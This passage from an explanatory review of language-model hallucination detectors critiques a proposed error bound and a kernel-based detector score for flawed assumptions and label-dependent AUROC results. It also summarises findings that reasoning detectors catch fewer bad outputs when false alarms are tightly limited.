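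The theorem assumes that the vectors have finite variance, that a small edit to the text changes its vector only slightly, and that the average output responds smoothly to small disturbances inside the model. The second assumption is awkward for mathematics, where changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. If the vectors barely differ, the distance between them is weak evidence of correctness.

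The proof also assumes that the model's average output is a kind of best approximation to the truth within what the model can represent, and that one of the ratios in the first term is about 1. It uses one symbol for both the set of reachable representations and the whole space that contains the correct answer. Under the second meaning, the smallest distance is zero and the data-driven term disappears.

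The reasoning-driven term has a more serious problem. Concentration inequalities bound the *probability* that an average strays by more than ε, but the proof uses the exponential factor to bound the distance itself. As written, the term goes to zero as the number of samples grows, even though drawing more answers can't bring the one the user received any closer to the average.

Even a corrected version would separate errors that repeat from errors that vary, rather than recall from reasoning, and both types of error occur in both kinds of task. If a model makes the same arithmetic mistake in every solution, its output never differs from the average, so the whole error counts as data-driven. If it guesses a different birthplace for an obscure painter each time, the variation counts as reasoning-driven.

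The detector itself is simpler than the bound. It starts from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly two inputs would affect the model's parameters in training. If G is the matrix of these similarities for slightly altered versions of the input, the score is

det(G) + log σ_max − log κ²

Here σ_max is the most that any step amplifies a disturbance, and κ is the ratio of G's largest to its smallest eigenvalue. Zeng and colleagues treat a large determinant as good and a large κ as bad, so a higher score should mean a more reliable answer. It is puzzling, then, that a larger σ_max also raises the score.

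These detectors' best reported AUROC scores are 0.85 on RAGTruth, 0.82 on MATH-500 and 0.77 on TruthfulQA. However, the scores depend heavily on how answers are labelled. On GSM8K, the score is 0.75 to 0.79 with four Llama models when the labels come from ROUGE, but 0.60 to 0.64 when a language model judges the answers. ROUGE is particularly unsuitable for arithmetic because a wrong number may be the only word that differs from the reference.

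Zeng and colleagues also used the score to choose between partial solutions as Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved MATH-500 problems, which raised accuracy from 72.7% to 81.0%. This is better evidence that the score is useful, because it doesn't depend on ROUGE ranking hallucinations correctly. But perplexity used in the same way gave 77.1%, and the best rival gave 78.0%, only 15 fewer correct answers out of 500 than the score.

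### When the detector reasons too

Eliav and colleagues found that a language model often checks answers more accurately when it writes its own structured chain of thought. But a company that checks 10,000 correct answers a day may care more about false alarms than accuracy. At a false-alarm rate of 17%, the model would wrongly flag 1,700 of those answers.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested detectors with and without reasoning when the detectors could flag at most 1% of good outputs. The two tasks were spotting unsafe text and checking answers against a source. Reasoning usually raised accuracy but lowered the share of bad outputs caught at that limit. For a Llama-3-8B model trained to spot unsafe text, the share fell from 40.0% without reasoning to 13.8% with it.

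The cause resembles what happens when a model reasons before answering. As the chain of reasoning gets longer, the detector's probability moves toward 0 or 1, even when the detector is wrong. In one case, the estimated probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. Suppose a detector scores 1,000 correct answers and assigns 20 of them a near-certain probability of being wrong. To allow only 10 false alarms, the threshold has to be higher than 10 of those 20 scores, and many real errors will fall below it.

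AUROC can hide this drop in detection because it averages over all thresholds. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning generally improved AUROC even where it made detection worse at the 1% limit. A detector with a good AUROC on mathematics could have the same weakness.

Lynx-8B is a model trained to check answers against documents. With reasoning on, it was right 83% of the time across six datasets. At the 1% limit, it caught 35% of hallucinations overall, but only 3% on DROP, which tests inference. It also caught only 7% on RAGTruth, so the need for inference can't be the only reason for the low figures.

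Reasoning doesn't always hurt detection under a strict limit on false alarms. On CovidQA, a COVID-19 question set, QwQ-32B caught 71% of hallucinations with reasoning and 27% without it. It already made few false alarms on that dataset, so a strict threshold caused it to miss fewer hallucinations than it did elsewhere. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised the figure to 79%, and across the six datasets the average usually matched or beat the better mode. None of those datasets includes worked mathematical solutions for the detector to check.
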